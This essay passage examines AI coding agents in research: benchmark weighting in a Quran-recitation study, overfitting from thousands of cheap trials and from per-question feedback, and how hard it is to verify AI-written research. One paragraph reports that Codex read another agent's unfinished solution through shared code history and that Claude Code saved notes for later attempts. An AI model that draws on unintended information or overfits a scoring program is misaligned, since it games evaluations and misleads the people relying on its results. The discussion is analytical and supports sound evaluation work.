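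The memorised answers disappeared. The researchers had expected Codex's programs to do worse on hidden recordings, and they did on the full score, but only because one program accepted a recording it should have refused. Only two of the 107 recordings weren't recitation, so a mistake on one of them carried a penalty of 0.5, more than all of that program's other errors combined. On the rest of the task, Codex's programs were better and more consistent. The ranking of the two agents therefore depended on how much weight the formula gave to the few recordings that weren't recitation.

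The same weighting affects the study's most striking practical result. The best program scored 0.079 (lower is better) against 0.760 for the app's hand-built program, which had taken months of incremental work, and replaced it. The improvement is roughly tenfold on the full score but about threefold without the refusal part, because half a point of the difference comes from one recording that the old program failed to refuse. A threefold improvement is still large, although the researchers picked the winner using the hidden recordings, which makes its score slightly too favourable.

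The two studies are better evidence of cause and effect than any count of papers, because the same agents with the same formula wrote different kinds of program when the scoring conditions changed. The researchers changed four things at once, so they can't say which one mattered most. Each agent made three attempts at a single task, so the results also don't show that Codex generally memorises or that Claude Code generally doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that one of the agents had helped to write the test software.

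### When thousands of trials are cheap

A person who tests ten ideas a month can't take much advantage of luck. An agent that tests thousands can. Suppose that a program gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, so that chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 1.26 points. If an agent makes many equally good variants with independent errors, the best score will exceed the true one by the following amounts on average:

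| Variants tested | Apparent gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 4.9 points |

Picking the best of many finished programs does limited harm. Real variants share many of their errors, which makes the gains smaller, and going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 adds little.

Building on each successful change is riskier because lucky gains add up. Suppose that no change makes the program better in general, but each alters its answers to ten questions on a 1,000-question test, and each altered answer is as likely to become right as wrong. If the agent keeps only the changes that raise the score, it gains 1.23 questions per trial on average. After 100 trials, the score could be 12 points higher with no improvement on new questions.

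Feedback on individual questions speeds up overfitting further. The theoretical limits on overfitting that make ImageNet look safe apply to people who see only their overall accuracy. An agent that can read the correct answers to the questions it missed can overfit without relying on luck. Researchers found little overfitting in past competitions between people, but that is weak evidence that agents working with open scoring programs won't overfit.

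Agents may also find information that nobody meant to give them. While preparing their second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues found that Codex, during one attempt, had read another agent's unfinished solution through the shared code history. Claude Code twice saved notes for future attempts. The researchers discarded the affected attempts and gave each new one a fresh copy of the files with no history.

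Checking results is harder than producing them. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find faults in AI-written research, using sets of projects in which half had the fault being tested. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the code and the logs of every experiment. The researchers planted some of the faults, so the figures could be different for natural mistakes.

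Agents could also make research more varied, since they can spend a night testing an idea with too little chance of success to justify a doctoral student's time. The Quran study provides no evidence of this, as every attempt in the first study found the same basic method. An agent that discards every change that doesn't immediately raise the score will also abandon ideas that need several steps to improve it. Developers could let agents work longer on ideas that score poorly at first and use hidden data only for occasional checks. If they check the hidden data after every experiment, the score on it becomes another target to optimise.
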